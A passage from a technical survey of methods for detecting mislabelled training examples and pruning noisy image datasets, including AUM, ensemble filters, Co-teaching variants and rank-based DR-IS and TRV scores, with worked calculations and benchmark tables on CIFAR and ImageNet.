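Pleiss and colleagues stop early for this reason. They also need a cutoff, because a suitable AUM value differs between data sets. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the *correctly* labelled images had a negative AUM. They obtain a cutoff without any trusted labels, by adding errors of their own:

1. Choose N/(c + 1) training examples at random, where c is the number of classes, and give them all a new label that belongs to no real class.
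2. Train a network up to the first drop in the learning rate, and record the AUM of every example.
3. Take the 99th percentile of the AUM values of these *threshold samples*.
4. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below that value.
5. Repeat with different threshold samples, to score the examples used in the first round.

The network can fit the invented class only by memorizing its samples, so threshold samples should behave like mislabelled ones. Each of the two runs stops about halfway through training, so the procedure takes roughly as much computation as training one network.

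The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small residual network, converted from the published error rates. In the last two rows, each wrong label is the class that follows the true one in a fixed order.

| Corruption | All data | After AUM cleaning | Correctly labelled data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 75.0% | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| 40%, random | 56.7% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| 80%, random | 16.6% | 54.4% | 87.4% |
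| 20%, next class | 76.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| 40%, next class | 56.3% | 58.7% | 89.2% |

Cleaning also helped on data that nobody had corrupted. Removing 13% of CIFAR-100 raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.2%, and removing 17.8% of a 50-class set of web images raised it from 78.6% to 80.2%. Removing 2.7% of ImageNet made no real difference.

The failure in the last row follows from how the cutoff works. Suppose 40% of birds carry the label "dog" and the network cannot tell which ones, so it gives every bird a probability of about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog". The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a mislabelled bird has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. A bird among the threshold samples has a label that makes up only one eleventh of the data, so its margin is about ln(0.09/0.55) = −1.8. A cutoff near that value misses the mislabelled birds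 because their margins are above it. Pleiss and colleagues consider such extreme, systematic noise uncommon in practice. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but an adversary can choose this kind of noise, and concentrating errors on a single class requires corrupting a much smaller share of the data set.

### A detector trained on loss histories

The scores so far summarize a training history with a hand-chosen formula. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, train a network to do this instead. They take an almost clean data set, falsify some of its labels, train an ordinary classifier on it and record the probability the classifier assigns to each example's given label at every epoch. They then train an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, to predict from each example's sequence of probabilities whether its label was falsified. To check another data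 set, they train a classifier on it, record the same sequences and feed them to the trained LSTM.

They report that a detector trained on CIFAR-100 worked on five other image collections without retraining and found errors more precisely than AUM. The data to be cleaned need no trusted labels, but the detector must be trained on a data set whose labels are mostly right. It was also trained only on the kinds of error they introduced, which included confusions between similar classes but not errors designed to look like correct labels during training.

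### Pruning by the shape of the loss curve

*Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) extends the use of training histories to *dynamic pruning*, which chooses a new subset at every epoch. InfoBatch, an earlier dynamic pruning method, drops a share of the examples whose loss is below the mean and rescales the gradients so that the expected update stays the same. This keeps mislabeled examples, because their losses are large. The paper's AlignPrune module replaces the loss in such methods with an alignment score. For each example, it stores the losses of the last N epochs, normally 25, and computes the Pearson correlation between this sequence and the average loss of a clean reference set over the same epochs. It then drops examples with low correlation.

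The correlation depends on the shape of the loss curve but not on its height. Suppose the reference loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The loss of a hard example with a correct label may fall from 3.0 to 2.8, 2.5 and 2.3, which is large throughout, but its correlation with the reference is 0.997. Loss alone would not separate this example from one with a wrong label whose loss goes 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 3.0, but the second example's correlation is −0.63.

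The same property can be a drawback once the network starts memorizing wrong labels. A wrong label may then have losses of 3.5, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0, which give it a correlation of 0.99. The score works before memorization starts. After that, it works only if the reference loss had already stopped falling when memorization began, which is plausible for held-out data but not certain.

The method's main requirement is a clean reference set, for which Qin and colleagues use 10,000 images on CIFAR by default. Ten images worked almost as well, except with 80% random flips, where 20 were enough. Qin and colleagues also replaced the clean set with examples that small-loss selection had picked from the noisy data. On CIFAR-100 with human label errors, this gave 56.0–56.8% accuracy, about the same as clean references, while a random noisy reference gave 53.7–54.1%. The method therefore doesn't need trusted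 labels if small-loss selection works, but without them it has the weaknesses of small-loss selection. Qin and colleagues report gains of up to 6.3 points over the methods it is added to.

The AlignPrune paper presents preserving InfoBatch's unbiased gradients as an advantage. This is doubtful when labels are wrong, for the same reason as in importance sampling. One of the paper's own experiments supports this doubt. Raising r from 0.5 to 1 drops every low-scoring example, so none remains to carry extra weight. This improved accuracy under all five kinds of noise but reduced it when the labels were clean.

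### EL2N normalized within each class

EL2N itself has also changed sides. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, a paper from June 2026, use it to discard high scorers. Because some classes are harder than others, they average each example's EL2N over all epochs and compare it with the examples that carry the same label:

s = 0.6745 · (EL2N − median) / MAD,

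where MAD is the median distance from the class median. In an easy class with median 0.2 and MAD 0.1, an EL2N of 0.9 gives s = 4.7. In a hard class with median 0.6 and MAD 0.2, the same EL2N gives only 1.0.

The method adds two measurements from the network's last layer of features. One is the share of an example's nearest neighbours that have a different label, using √n neighbours for a class of n examples, or about 71 for a class of 5,000. The other is the distance to the nearest of c cluster centres, where c is the number of classes. The method then divides the data with a mixture of two Gaussians, as in DivideMix but in three dimensions, and removes the cluster with the higher mean EL2N. It doesn't require a known corruption rate or a hand-set cutoff, but it starts from a pretrained network.

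Tests with randomly flipped labels show where this method works. *Precision* is the share of removed examples that were mislabelled, and *recall* is the share of mislabelled examples that the method removed. All figures are for ResNet50.

| Data set and corruption rate | Precision | Recall | Precision without EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 34.5% | 99.4% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 95.8% | 94.9% | 95.8% |
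| ImageNet-100, 5% | 20.1% | 99.6% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet-100, 20% | 91.9% | 98.6% | 63.3% |

ImageNet-100 has about 130,000 training images. At a corruption rate of 5%, the method finds nearly all of the 6,500 wrong labels but also removes about 26,000 correctly labelled images, a fifth of the data set. A two-cluster mixture always produces a second cluster, which fills with hard examples when few labels are wrong. Fang and colleagues accept these removals in exchange for high recall, and note that retrained networks sometimes lost accuracy at low corruption rates. Adding EL2N gave a large improvement in only one of the four rows, and in another it lowered precision by nearly 12 points.

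Using the class median assumes that most examples with a given label are labelled correctly, and experiments with random flips don't test this assumption. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its 10 classes, so an adversary who can change just over 10% of the labels could change them all to "dog", and more than half of the images labelled "dog" would then show something else.

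## Disagreement between independently trained models

Most of the scores so far compare a network's predictions with the given label. When several networks are trained separately on the same data, we can also compare their predictions with each other. The literature uses "disagreement" for both comparisons, although they measure different things. If networks A and B both predict "cat" for a picture labelled "dog", they disagree with the label but not with each other.

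| A predicts | B predicts | Disagreement with the label | Disagreement between A and B | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | both networks | no | wrong label, or a rare dog |
| cat | dog | one network | yes | picture near the border between classes |
| dog | dog | neither network | no | ordinary dog, or a wrong label both have learned |

If the networks' predictions differ from an image's label, that is evidence that the label is wrong. Disagreement between the networks is evidence that the data do not yet determine the prediction, so training on the image may still be useful. Some methods use only one of these signals, and the more recent ones try to combine them.

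### Voting on the labels

Ensemble filters remove examples whose labels disagree with the predictions of several classifiers. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (2011, first published in 1999) split the training data into n parts and train m different learning algorithms on all parts but one. The resulting classifiers predict the labels of the part left out, and the procedure repeats until every part has been left out once. A *majority filter* drops an example when more than half of the classifiers predict a different label, and a *consensus filter* drops it only when all of them do. No classifier trains on the labels it checks, so memorization cannot hide a wrong label as it can when a network scores its own training data.

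Discarding a label when a majority of classifiers flag it removes more wrong labels than requiring all of them to flag it, but also removes more right ones. Suppose each of three classifiers flags 20% of the right labels and misses 20% of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. The majority rule discards a right label with probability 3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104 and keeps a wrong one with the same probability. The unanimous rule discards a right label with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 and keeps a wrong one with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

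| Filter | Right labels dropped | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1,800 | 200 |
| Majority of three | 936 | 104 |
| Consensus of three | 72 | 488 |

Brodley and Friedl therefore recommend the consensus filter when data are scarce and the majority filter when data are plentiful. They tested both with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier. One task was to identify land cover from satellite measurements of vegetation, using a data set of 3,398 places. They added errors by swapping labels between pairs of classes that an expert considered easy to confuse. With 14.2% of labels wrong, the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 76.5% accuracy on the unfiltered data, 82.8% after the consensus filter and 85.0% after the majority filter. With no added errors, filtering changed its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

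The benefit of voting depends on the classifiers making independent errors. If all three err on the same examples, the vote is no better than a single classifier. Shared errors are likely on exceptions to a general rule, because these look mislabelled to any classifier that has learned only the rule. Partly for this reason, Brodley and Friedl use different algorithms instead of several copies of the same one. They hope that at least one will be suited to learning the exception, in which case the consensus filter keeps it.

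### Training where two networks disagree

The use of disagreement between models to select data comes from active learning, where inputs are easy to obtain but labels are not. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee in 1992. The method draws two hypotheses at random from all those that fit the labels collected so far, and requests the label of a new input when the two predict different classes, because that label will rule out at least one of them. It assumes that the labels it receives are correct.

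Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, applied the idea to noisy labels. They argue that late in ordinary training, most of the remaining corrections come from wrong labels. Consider two classes, 10% random flips, and a network that predicts the true class 98% of the time, whether or not the label was flipped. It disagrees with the label on 0.98 · 0.10 = 9.8% of examples because the label is wrong, and on 0.02 · 0.90 = 1.8% because its prediction is wrong. About 84% of its corrections therefore push it toward the wrong class.

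The Decoupling algorithm trains two networks from different random starts. In each batch, both networks take an ordinary training step using only the examples on which they predict different classes. The labels determine the direction of the step but not which examples it uses. When labels are flipped at random, the share of wrong labels among the examples used therefore stays near 10% instead of rising to 84%. Strictly, this requires fresh examples, because over many epochs on the same data, memorized labels begin to affect the predictions and therefore which examples the networks disagree on.

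Decoupling cannot correct a mistake that both networks share. If they start identical, they never disagree and never train. Different random starts help only partly, as Malach and Shalev-Shwartz show with a linear classifier that has a separate weight for every possible input. With probability 1/4, both random starts assign an input to the same wrong class, and no later step changes that. The classifier is then wrong on about a quarter of inputs even if every label is correct. Training normally for a period before switching to Decoupling lowers this error rate to the order of ε³ under random label flips, or roughly 0.001 when ε is 0.1.

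They followed this advice in their main experiment, which trained networks to classify faces by gender using labels from an online service that guesses gender from a name. After 5,000 iterations of ordinary training and 25,000 with the new rule, the network averaged 92.2% accuracy over the two classes, against 88.9% for ordinary training throughout. The difference was smaller, 93.6% against 92.2%, when they used clean test data to pick each method's best iteration. Much of the gain came from avoiding the late decline in accuracy that memorization causes.

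### Why some methods keep disagreement and others remove it

Co-teaching, in which each of two networks picks small-loss examples for the other, depends on the networks making different mistakes. Xia, Han and colleagues point out in *Combating Noisy Labels with Sample Selection by Mining High-Discrepancy Examples* (2023) that the two networks become more alike as training goes on. Once they agree on everything, exchanging examples is no better than having one network choose its own, and the selected examples again reinforce the mistakes of the network that chose them.

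Co-teaching+ (2019) is designed to keep its two networks from becoming too similar. It first selects the examples on which the networks predict different classes, as Decoupling does. From these, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is small, and the other network trains on them. With 40% of the MNIST labels wrong, Co-teaching+ used an average of only 6–10% of the training examples per epoch, depending on the type of error.

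JoCoR (2020) does the reverse, penalising differences between the two networks' predicted probabilities and selecting examples with a small joint loss. It treats agreement as evidence for a label because two networks with different starting points should agree more easily on a right label than on a wrong one, since only the right label follows from patterns that both can learn. But selecting by agreement also favours easy examples, and Xia and colleagues argue that this hurts when some classes are rare and their examples hard.

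The methods differ mainly in how they use the second network. Some use it to catch the first network's mistakes, which requires the two networks to stay different. Others use it to confirm labels, so they count disagreement between the networks against an example.

Xia and colleagues' own method, CoDis, uses both signals in one score:

score = (cross-entropy loss) − α · JS(p₁, p₂),

and each network picks the lowest-scoring examples for the other. Here α is a constant weight, not the keep fraction. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two predictions are equal and at most ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose the networks give a label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, with the rest on one other class. Both predict the label, so Co-teaching+ would drop the example. The divergence is 0.063, and with α = 1 the second network's score is 0.511 − 0.063 = 0.448. If both networks gave the label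 0.6, the score would be 0.511. CoDis therefore prefers the example on which the networks differ, without requiring that they predict different classes. The weakness is that a wrong label that only one network has begun to memorize gets the same kind of bonus.

Xia and colleagues compared the methods' test accuracies. Clothing1M is a set of a million product photographs from shopping sites, with naturally occurring labeling errors.

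| Method | What it trains on | CIFAR-10, 40% random flips | MNIST, 45% confusions between similar classes | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | small losses | 78.0% | 76.2% | 67.9% |
| Decoupling | different predicted classes | 55.6% | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| Co-teaching+ | both conditions | 62.9% | 93.5% | 63.8% |
| JoCoR | small joint loss, with a penalty on differences | 76.7% | 80.5% | 69.1% |
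| CoDis | small loss minus discrepancy | 77.6% | 99.0% | 71.6% |

The results in the table do not consistently support either side of the argument. Requiring that the models predict different classes scored at least 15 points lower than Co-teaching under random flips, but it helped under systematic confusions on MNIST. Decoupling did worst under random flips, probably because it has no step for avoiding wrong labels and only keeps their share from rising. CoDis did well throughout, though these experiments come from the paper that introduced it, and under random flips it was no better than plain Co-teaching.

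### Ranking the losses of several proxies

Horváth and colleagues also combine the two kinds of disagreement, but they train their networks independently, with no exchange of examples. They train K small proxies on the corrupted data, usually three with different architectures, and stop at epoch 20 to score the examples. For each proxy, they sort all N examples from lowest to highest loss. The *loss rank* ρᵢₖ of example i under proxy k is its position in that order divided by N, so the hardest example has a loss rank of 1.

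A wrong label contradicts the patterns that every proxy learns early, so every proxy ranks the mislabelled example among the hardest. A correctly labelled example near the border between two classes may be hard for one proxy and easy for another, because small changes in the starting weights or the order of the data move the border across it.

Two scores follow from the ranks. The DR-IS score (disagreement-regularized importance sampling) is the variance of an example's rank across proxies,

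σ̂ᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (ρᵢₖ − ρ̄ᵢ)²,

where ρ̄ᵢ is its mean rank. The *total rank variance*, or TRV, uses only the mean:

b̂ᵢ = ρ̄ᵢ(1 − ρ̄ᵢ).

TRV is highest, at 0.25, when an example's mean difficulty rank is 0.5, and falls to zero as the mean approaches 0 or 1. For a borderline example with ranks 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.567. The squared deviations are 0.071, 0.111 and 0.004, so the DR-IS score is 0.187/3 = 0.062, and TRV is 0.567 · 0.433 = 0.246.

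| Example | Ranks | Mean rank | DR-IS | TRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| Borderline, right label | 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.062 | 0.246 |
| Easy, right label | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.048 |
| Flipped label that escaped one proxy | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.056 | 0.139 |

In the main CIFAR-10 test, with 25% high-norm flips, the cutoff for keeping the top quarter of the data was about 0.02 for DR-IS scores and about 0.24 for TRV scores. Both cutoffs would keep the borderline example and drop the flipped and easy ones. They differ on the last row, a mislabeled example that is hardest under two proxies but only moderately hard under the third.

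This difference resembles the one between the consensus and majority filters. DR-IS keeps an example if even one proxy disagrees with the others, whereas TRV needs the average to be near the middle. The more lenient rule helps keep rare, correctly labeled examples, since an unusual dog that only one proxy has learned to recognize could also have ranks of 1, 1 and 0.5. Neither score can distinguish that image from a mislabeled one with the same ranks.

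The table also shows that DR-IS cannot distinguish the flipped label from the easy example. Both have the same score because variance does not depend on whether the ranks cluster at the top or the bottom. TRV has almost the same symmetry. This does little harm when the rule keeps only high-scoring examples, but with a large keep fraction it must also take both flipped labels and easy examples.

### Why one score samples and the other prunes

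TRV owes its name to a decomposition. Pick a proxy and a second example at random, and let Z be 1 if example i has at least as large a loss as the second example under that proxy, and 0 otherwise. For a fixed proxy k, the probability that Z = 1 is ρᵢₖ. Over all proxies it is ρ̄ᵢ, so the variance of Z is ρ̄ᵢ(1 − ρ̄ᵢ), which is TRV. The law of total variance splits it into the variation between proxies and the average variation within a proxy:

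ρ̄ᵢ(1 − ρ̄ᵢ) = σ̂ᵢ² + Wᵢ, with Wᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ ρᵢₖ(1 − ρᵢₖ).

For the escaped label, W is (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.083, and adding 0.056 gives 0.139, as in the table. DR-IS is therefore the part of TRV that comes from disagreement between proxies.

For importance sampling, what matters is x, the mean score of the wrong labels divided by the mean score of the whole data set. Each proxy's ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so W always averages about 1/6 over the data set. The mean of the DR-IS score depends on how similar the proxies are. It equals approximately

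(1 − 1/K)(1 − r̄)/12,

where r̄ is the average rank correlation between two proxies. With K = 3 and r̄ ≈ 0.75, this is 0.014. The within-proxy part thus makes up more than nine tenths of TRV's mean.

W is also the part that separates wrong labels less well. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the mean rank of a wrong label was near 0.85 instead of 1, so W still averaged 0.12 for wrong labels, about 0.7 of its overall mean. Their DR-IS scores averaged only 0.006, less than half the overall mean. These ratios give x = 0.44 for DR-IS and 0.69 for TRV. With the usual smoothing of ξ = 0.1, the visit identity then predicts that DR-IS draws wrong labels 0.49 times as often as uniform sampling does, and TRV 0.72 times as often. The measured rates match these predictions, so DR-IS is the better sampler.

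Pruning depends only on the order of the scores. If two proxies rank an example at 1 and the third ranks it at 1 − δ, its DR-IS score is 2δ²/9, which exceeds 0.02 once δ is above 0.3. TRV would keep the example only if its mean rank, 1 − δ/3, fell below about 0.6, which would require an impossible δ of more than 1.2. Nearly a quarter of the wrong labels fell outside the top fifth of the ranks under exactly one proxy. DR-IS kept 9–11% of these, and TRV kept at most one example. This group accounts for about two thirds of the difference in subset contamination, which was 7.2% for DR-IS and 3.6% for TRV.

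The decomposition is exact, but the division of roles is partly empirical because it depends on where the wrong labels rank. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, DR-IS gave a cleaner subset than TRV.

### Why ranks and not losses

Using the variance of the losses instead of their ranks fails badly, because high losses can vary widely while their ranks barely change. Suppose a mislabelled picture has losses of 8, 10 and 12 under the three proxies, while a borderline picture has losses of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.6. The variances are 2.7 and 0.3, which suggests that the proxies disagree more about the mislabelled picture. But if almost every other loss in the data set is below 8, that picture's rank is close to 1 under every proxy. The borderline picture's rank changes much more, because thousands of examples have losses between 0.2 and 1.5.

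In the same test, Horváth and colleagues kept the quarter of the data with the highest loss variance, and 53% of its labels were wrong. When they used ranks instead of raw losses, only 7% were wrong. Standardizing each proxy's losses first gave 54%, because it rescales the long tail of large losses without shortening it. Using eight proxies instead of three did not improve selection by loss variance either. The gain from measuring disagreement therefore comes almost entirely from using ranks instead of raw losses.

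### Training with the DR-IS sampler

The online version keeps all the data and draws examples in proportion to their smoothed DR-IS scores. It computes the scores once, before training, and multiplies each loss by the exact importance weight. The table gives final CIFAR-10 test accuracy for VGG-19 after 160 epochs, averaged over three runs. "Best epoch" is uniform training stopped at the epoch with the highest test accuracy, which can't be identified without test labels.

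| Labels | Uniform | Uniform, best epoch | TRV sampler | DR-IS sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Random flips, 10% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
| Random flips, 25% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 79.9% | 87.0% |
| High-norm flips, 10% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| High-norm flips, 25% | 74.9% | 81.6% | 76.0% | 84.5% |

When labels were wrong, DR-IS beat uniform training by 2.6 to 9.6 points and uniform training's best epoch by 1.6 to 2.9 points. On clean data, it scored 1.2 points lower than uniform training. The visit share fell, as did the fraction of wrong labels that the network ended up fitting.

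| Labels | Visit share, DR-IS | Wrong labels fitted, uniform | Wrong labels fitted, DR-IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 10% | 3% | 60% | 8% |
| Random flips, 25% | 12% | 56% | 9% |
| High-norm flips, 10% | 4% | 97% | 17% |
| High-norm flips, 25% | 12% | 94% | 15% |

These results held up when Horváth and colleagues trained new proxies for every run, and when they used other networks to choose which images to mislabel. The human labeling errors in CIFAR-10N were a harder test. With 9% of labels wrong, accuracy rose only from 88.7% to 89.2%. With 40% wrong, it rose from 63.7% to 76.1%, but uniform training had reached 77.0% in its best epoch. On those labels, someone with a small trusted validation set might do as well by stopping uniform training early.

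The sampler is also less stable than uniform training because of its large weights, which averaged 4.5 on wrong labels in the main test. Without a learning-rate warm-up, one of three runs collapsed in the first epoch in each of three settings: high-norm flips of 40%, high-norm flips chosen by a VGG-16 network, and the main test with ξ reduced to 0.03. The loss of the collapsed runs stayed near ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. With a five-epoch warm-up, every run at the standard ξ = 0.1 converged, and the accuracy of runs that were already stable changed by less than half a point.

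### A hypothesis about finite training

The importance weights make wrong labels still count fully in the objective, yet the network fits far fewer of them. The difference must arise because training runs for a finite number of steps.

Horváth and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call a hypothesis. A wrong label with a DR-IS score near zero is sampled 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09 times as often as under uniform sampling. Over 160 epochs, the network sees it about 15 times instead of 160, and each step is 11 times as large. If memorization depends more on how often an example recurs early in training than on the total size of its steps, then the many steps on correctly labelled images that follow each push towards the wrong label undo that push before the network can memorize the label.

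Their training curves are consistent with this account. Under high-norm flips at 25%, the fraction of wrong labels that the network fits rises to 94% with uniform sampling but stays near 15% with DR-IS. They also compared DR-IS at ξ = 1 with the TRV sampler at ξ = 0.1, which visits wrong labels equally often. Accuracy was 76.1% and 76.0%, and the networks fitted 58% and 62% of the wrong labels, respectively. However, the two samplers also had similar average weights, 1.3 and 1.2, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of how often wrong labels are visited from the effect of noisier steps.

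Gradient-norm sampling is evidence against the hypothesis, at least in its simple form, that the number of exposures determines how many wrong labels a network memorizes. Under random flips, it visited wrong labels 5.9 times as often as uniform sampling at a corruption rate of 10%, and 2.5 times as often at 25%. Yet the network fitted fewer than 5% of them, less than under DR-IS. Reducing visits may still help, but some of the benefit probably comes from the noise that the uneven weights add.

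Horváth and colleagues did not test a sampler without the weights, though it would be a natural comparison. They kept the weights to ensure that any gain came only from the order and frequency of visits, and to limit the damage when the labels are clean.

### When the proxies give no useful disagreement

The scores become uninformative if the proxies are too alike. With identical proxies, every DR-IS score is zero, much as Decoupling stops when its two networks are identical. TRV is less affected because it needs only a mean rank. In the main test, TRV computed from a single ResNet-20 gave a subset contamination of 8.5%, compared with 3.6% from three proxies. The proxies may be too alike if a histogram of DR-IS scores piles up at zero without a long tail of larger values, and this check requires no clean labels.

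Models in an ensemble can share an architecture, because different starting weights and data orders produce enough disagreement. Horváth and colleagues found that a mixed-architecture ensemble did not disagree more about borderline examples, though they had expected it to. Subsets chosen by DR-IS had a contamination of 7.7% with three ResNet-20 networks, 6.4% with three MobileNetV2 networks and 7.2% with the mixed set.

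Scoring too late is a more serious problem. Once proxies begin to memorize, each fits a somewhat different set of wrong labels, so a wrong label can be hard for one proxy and easy for another, which makes it look like a borderline example. The next table shows the contamination in the quarter of the data with the highest DR-IS scores, from one run with 25% high-norm flips.

| Scoring epoch | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
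|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 proxies | 4.8% | 8.3% | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| 8 proxies | 3.4% | 10.0% | 20.9% | 18.3% |

Adding proxies helped at epoch 10 but hurt from epoch 20 on. A larger ensemble gives a more precise estimate of the variance, including the part caused by memorization. By epoch 100, 31.7% of the labels in the subset chosen with eight proxies were wrong, more than in a random subset. The learning rate had risen again by then, which may have contributed.

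One check for memorization is to correlate the scores from several epochs. In a run with eight proxies, the wrong labels' scores at epochs 80 and 100 had a correlation of 0.90 with each other but at most 0.10 with those from epochs 10 to 50. This suggests that the later scores measure something different from the earlier ones, presumably memorization. With three proxies, the method's usual number, the correlations are weak even before memorization, so the check is of little use. There is also no rule yet for choosing the scoring epoch on a new data set.

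Neither early scoring nor more proxies can correct a mistake that all the proxies share. Suppose 60% of the frogs in a data set are labeled "toad", and nothing in the pictures shows which ones. Every proxy will tend to give a frog a probability of about 0.6 for "toad" and 0.4 for "frog". The false labels then have a loss of 0.51 and the true ones 0.92, so consensus and majority filters both drop the correctly labeled frogs. If both groups rank in the harder half of the data, TRV also favors the false labels, since they are closer to the middle of the ranking. DR-IS can do little to help, because the proxies agree.

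Held-out data from the same source may not expose such errors either. Brodley and Friedl warned that high accuracy on that data may only mean that the classifier has learned the mistakes well.

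## How the filters compare on the same corrupted data

Most papers on filtering test their own method with their own choice of network, noise and keep fraction, so we cannot compare their published accuracies directly. Horváth and colleagues ran seven pruning rules on the same corrupted images, using scores from the same three proxies.

### Seven rules at a keep fraction of 0.25

The comparison uses a VGG-19 network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100. For each kind of corruption, every rule receives the same wrong labels and keeps a quarter of the data, 12,500 images. The final network then trains on that quarter for four times as many epochs as usual (640 instead of 160 on CIFAR-10), so it takes as many steps as it would on the full data. This isolates the effect of which images remain, but pruning saves no computation here. Most figures are averages of three runs, but on CIFAR-10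 the random and DR-IS figures for correct labels and for 25% high-norm flips are averages of seven.

Each rule keeps its highest-scoring examples. EL2N and the mean loss rank give the highest scores to the hardest examples, while AUM gives them to the easiest. The tables give test accuracy, except in the last column, which gives subset contamination under 25% high-norm flips.

| CIFAR-10 | All correct | Random flips, 10% | High-norm flips, 10% | High-norm flips, 25% | Contamination |
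|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 25.2% |
| EL2N | 83.6% | 27.5% | 46.3% | 9.4% | 86.6% |
| Mean rank | 78.8% | 28.2% | 41.9% | 9.0% | 87.1% |
| Forgetting | 87.4% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| AUM | 80.6% | 82.9% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 0.1% |
| DR-IS | 87.3% | 86.0% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 7.2% |
| TRV | 86.4% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 3.6% |

| CIFAR-100 | All correct | Random flips, 10% | High-norm flips, 10% | High-norm flips, 25% | Contamination |
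|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.1% | 54.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% | 25.2% |
| EL2N | 30.6% | 7.4% | 12.3% | 1.5% | 86.2% |
| Mean rank | 28.7% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 1.1% | 89.5% |
| Forgetting | 58.3% | 60.4% | 59.8% | 61.9% | 3.7% |
| AUM | 55.3% | 55.1% | 54.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| DR-IS | 63.7% | 62.0% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 5.5% |
| TRV | 65.5% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 61.6% | 2.5% |

TRV had the highest accuracy in every corrupted column except the last one for CIFAR-100, where forgetting was 0.3 points ahead, less than the variation between runs. TRV and the mean rank use the same numbers but gave very different results. On CIFAR-10 under the heavier corruption, keeping the images with the highest mean ranks gave 9.0% accuracy, and keeping those with mean ranks near one half gave 85.9%. With a single proxy, TRV reached 83.1%, more than DR-IS with three.

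The differences are large compared with the noise in the experiment. In each of the seven pairs of runs, DR-IS and random selection used the same wrong labels and starting weights. At 25% high-norm flips, the mean difference was 7.2 points with a standard deviation of 1.2, which gives a t-statistic of 15.5. With correct labels, DR-IS was slightly but consistently worse than random selection, by 0.4 points. The ranking also held when a different network chose which images to mislabel. On CIFAR-10, TRV beat random selection by 12.6 points when a ResNet-18 chose the images and by 11.8 points when a VGG-16 did.

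The forgetting results probably depend on how the preprint counts examples that the network never learns. Toneva and colleagues count them as forgotten infinitely often, which would put most wrong labels at the top of the ranking on CIFAR-100. Contamination was 3.7%, so the preprint's version probably gives them a low count instead. With 100 classes, a proxy seldom predicts a particular wrong label by accident, so it has few chances to forget one. Such accidents are more common with ten classes, which would explain why the same rule kept more wrong labels than random selection on CIFAR-10.

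### Why the cleanest subset is not the best

Under 25% high-norm flips on CIFAR-10, AUM kept about a dozen wrong labels and TRV kept about 450, yet training on TRV's selection gave accuracy more than six points higher. Most of this gap exists even when all the labels are correct. In that case, AUM was 7.2 points below random selection because it keeps the easiest images, while TRV was only 1.4 points below.

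Random selection then lost 13.1 points to corruption, AUM 0.9 and TRV 0.5. Both filters therefore prevented about 12 to 13 points of loss, but AUM started from a much worse choice of images. This comparison is approximate because each rule picks different images once some labels are wrong. Still, it indicates that reducing contamination from 3.6% to 0.1% gained almost nothing here, and not enough to offset the loss of informative images. At 10% high-norm flips, AUM did worse than random selection despite its cleaner subset.

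Contamination does not fully explain the failures of EL2N either. When 10% of the labels are wrong, only 5,000 images are mislabelled, so they can make up at most 40% of a 12,500-image subset. With 10% of labels flipped at random, EL2N scored 27.5%. A random quarter of the data with 40% wrong labels, from high-norm flips, scored 65.3%. The kinds of flip differ, but that probably does not explain so large a gap. EL2N also selects the hardest of the correctly labelled images, which apparently offset the wrong labels less well than ordinary images do.

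Corruption also changes whether pruning is worthwhile. With correct labels, VGG-19 reached 93.7% accuracy when trained on all 50,000 images, and no quarter of the data gave accuracy within five points of that. With 25% high-norm flips, training on the full data gave 74.9%, about the same as training on a random quarter and 11 points less than training on the quarter TRV selected.

### Keep fraction and corruption rate

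Keeping a quarter of the data favors the rank scores. Pleiss and colleagues designed AUM to remove a minority of suspicious examples, and it does much better when it discards less. Horváth and colleagues varied both the keep fraction and the rate of high-norm flips on CIFAR-10.

| Keep fraction | Corruption rate | Random | AUM | DR-IS | TRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 82.8% | 79.7% | 84.6% | **86.6%** |
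| 0.25 | 0.25 | 74.7% | 79.7% | 81.9% | **85.9%** |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 65.3% | 76.8% | 70.9% | **80.3%** |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 85.6% | 85.1% | 88.6% | **88.7%** |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 76.1% | 85.3% | 83.6% | **86.8%** |
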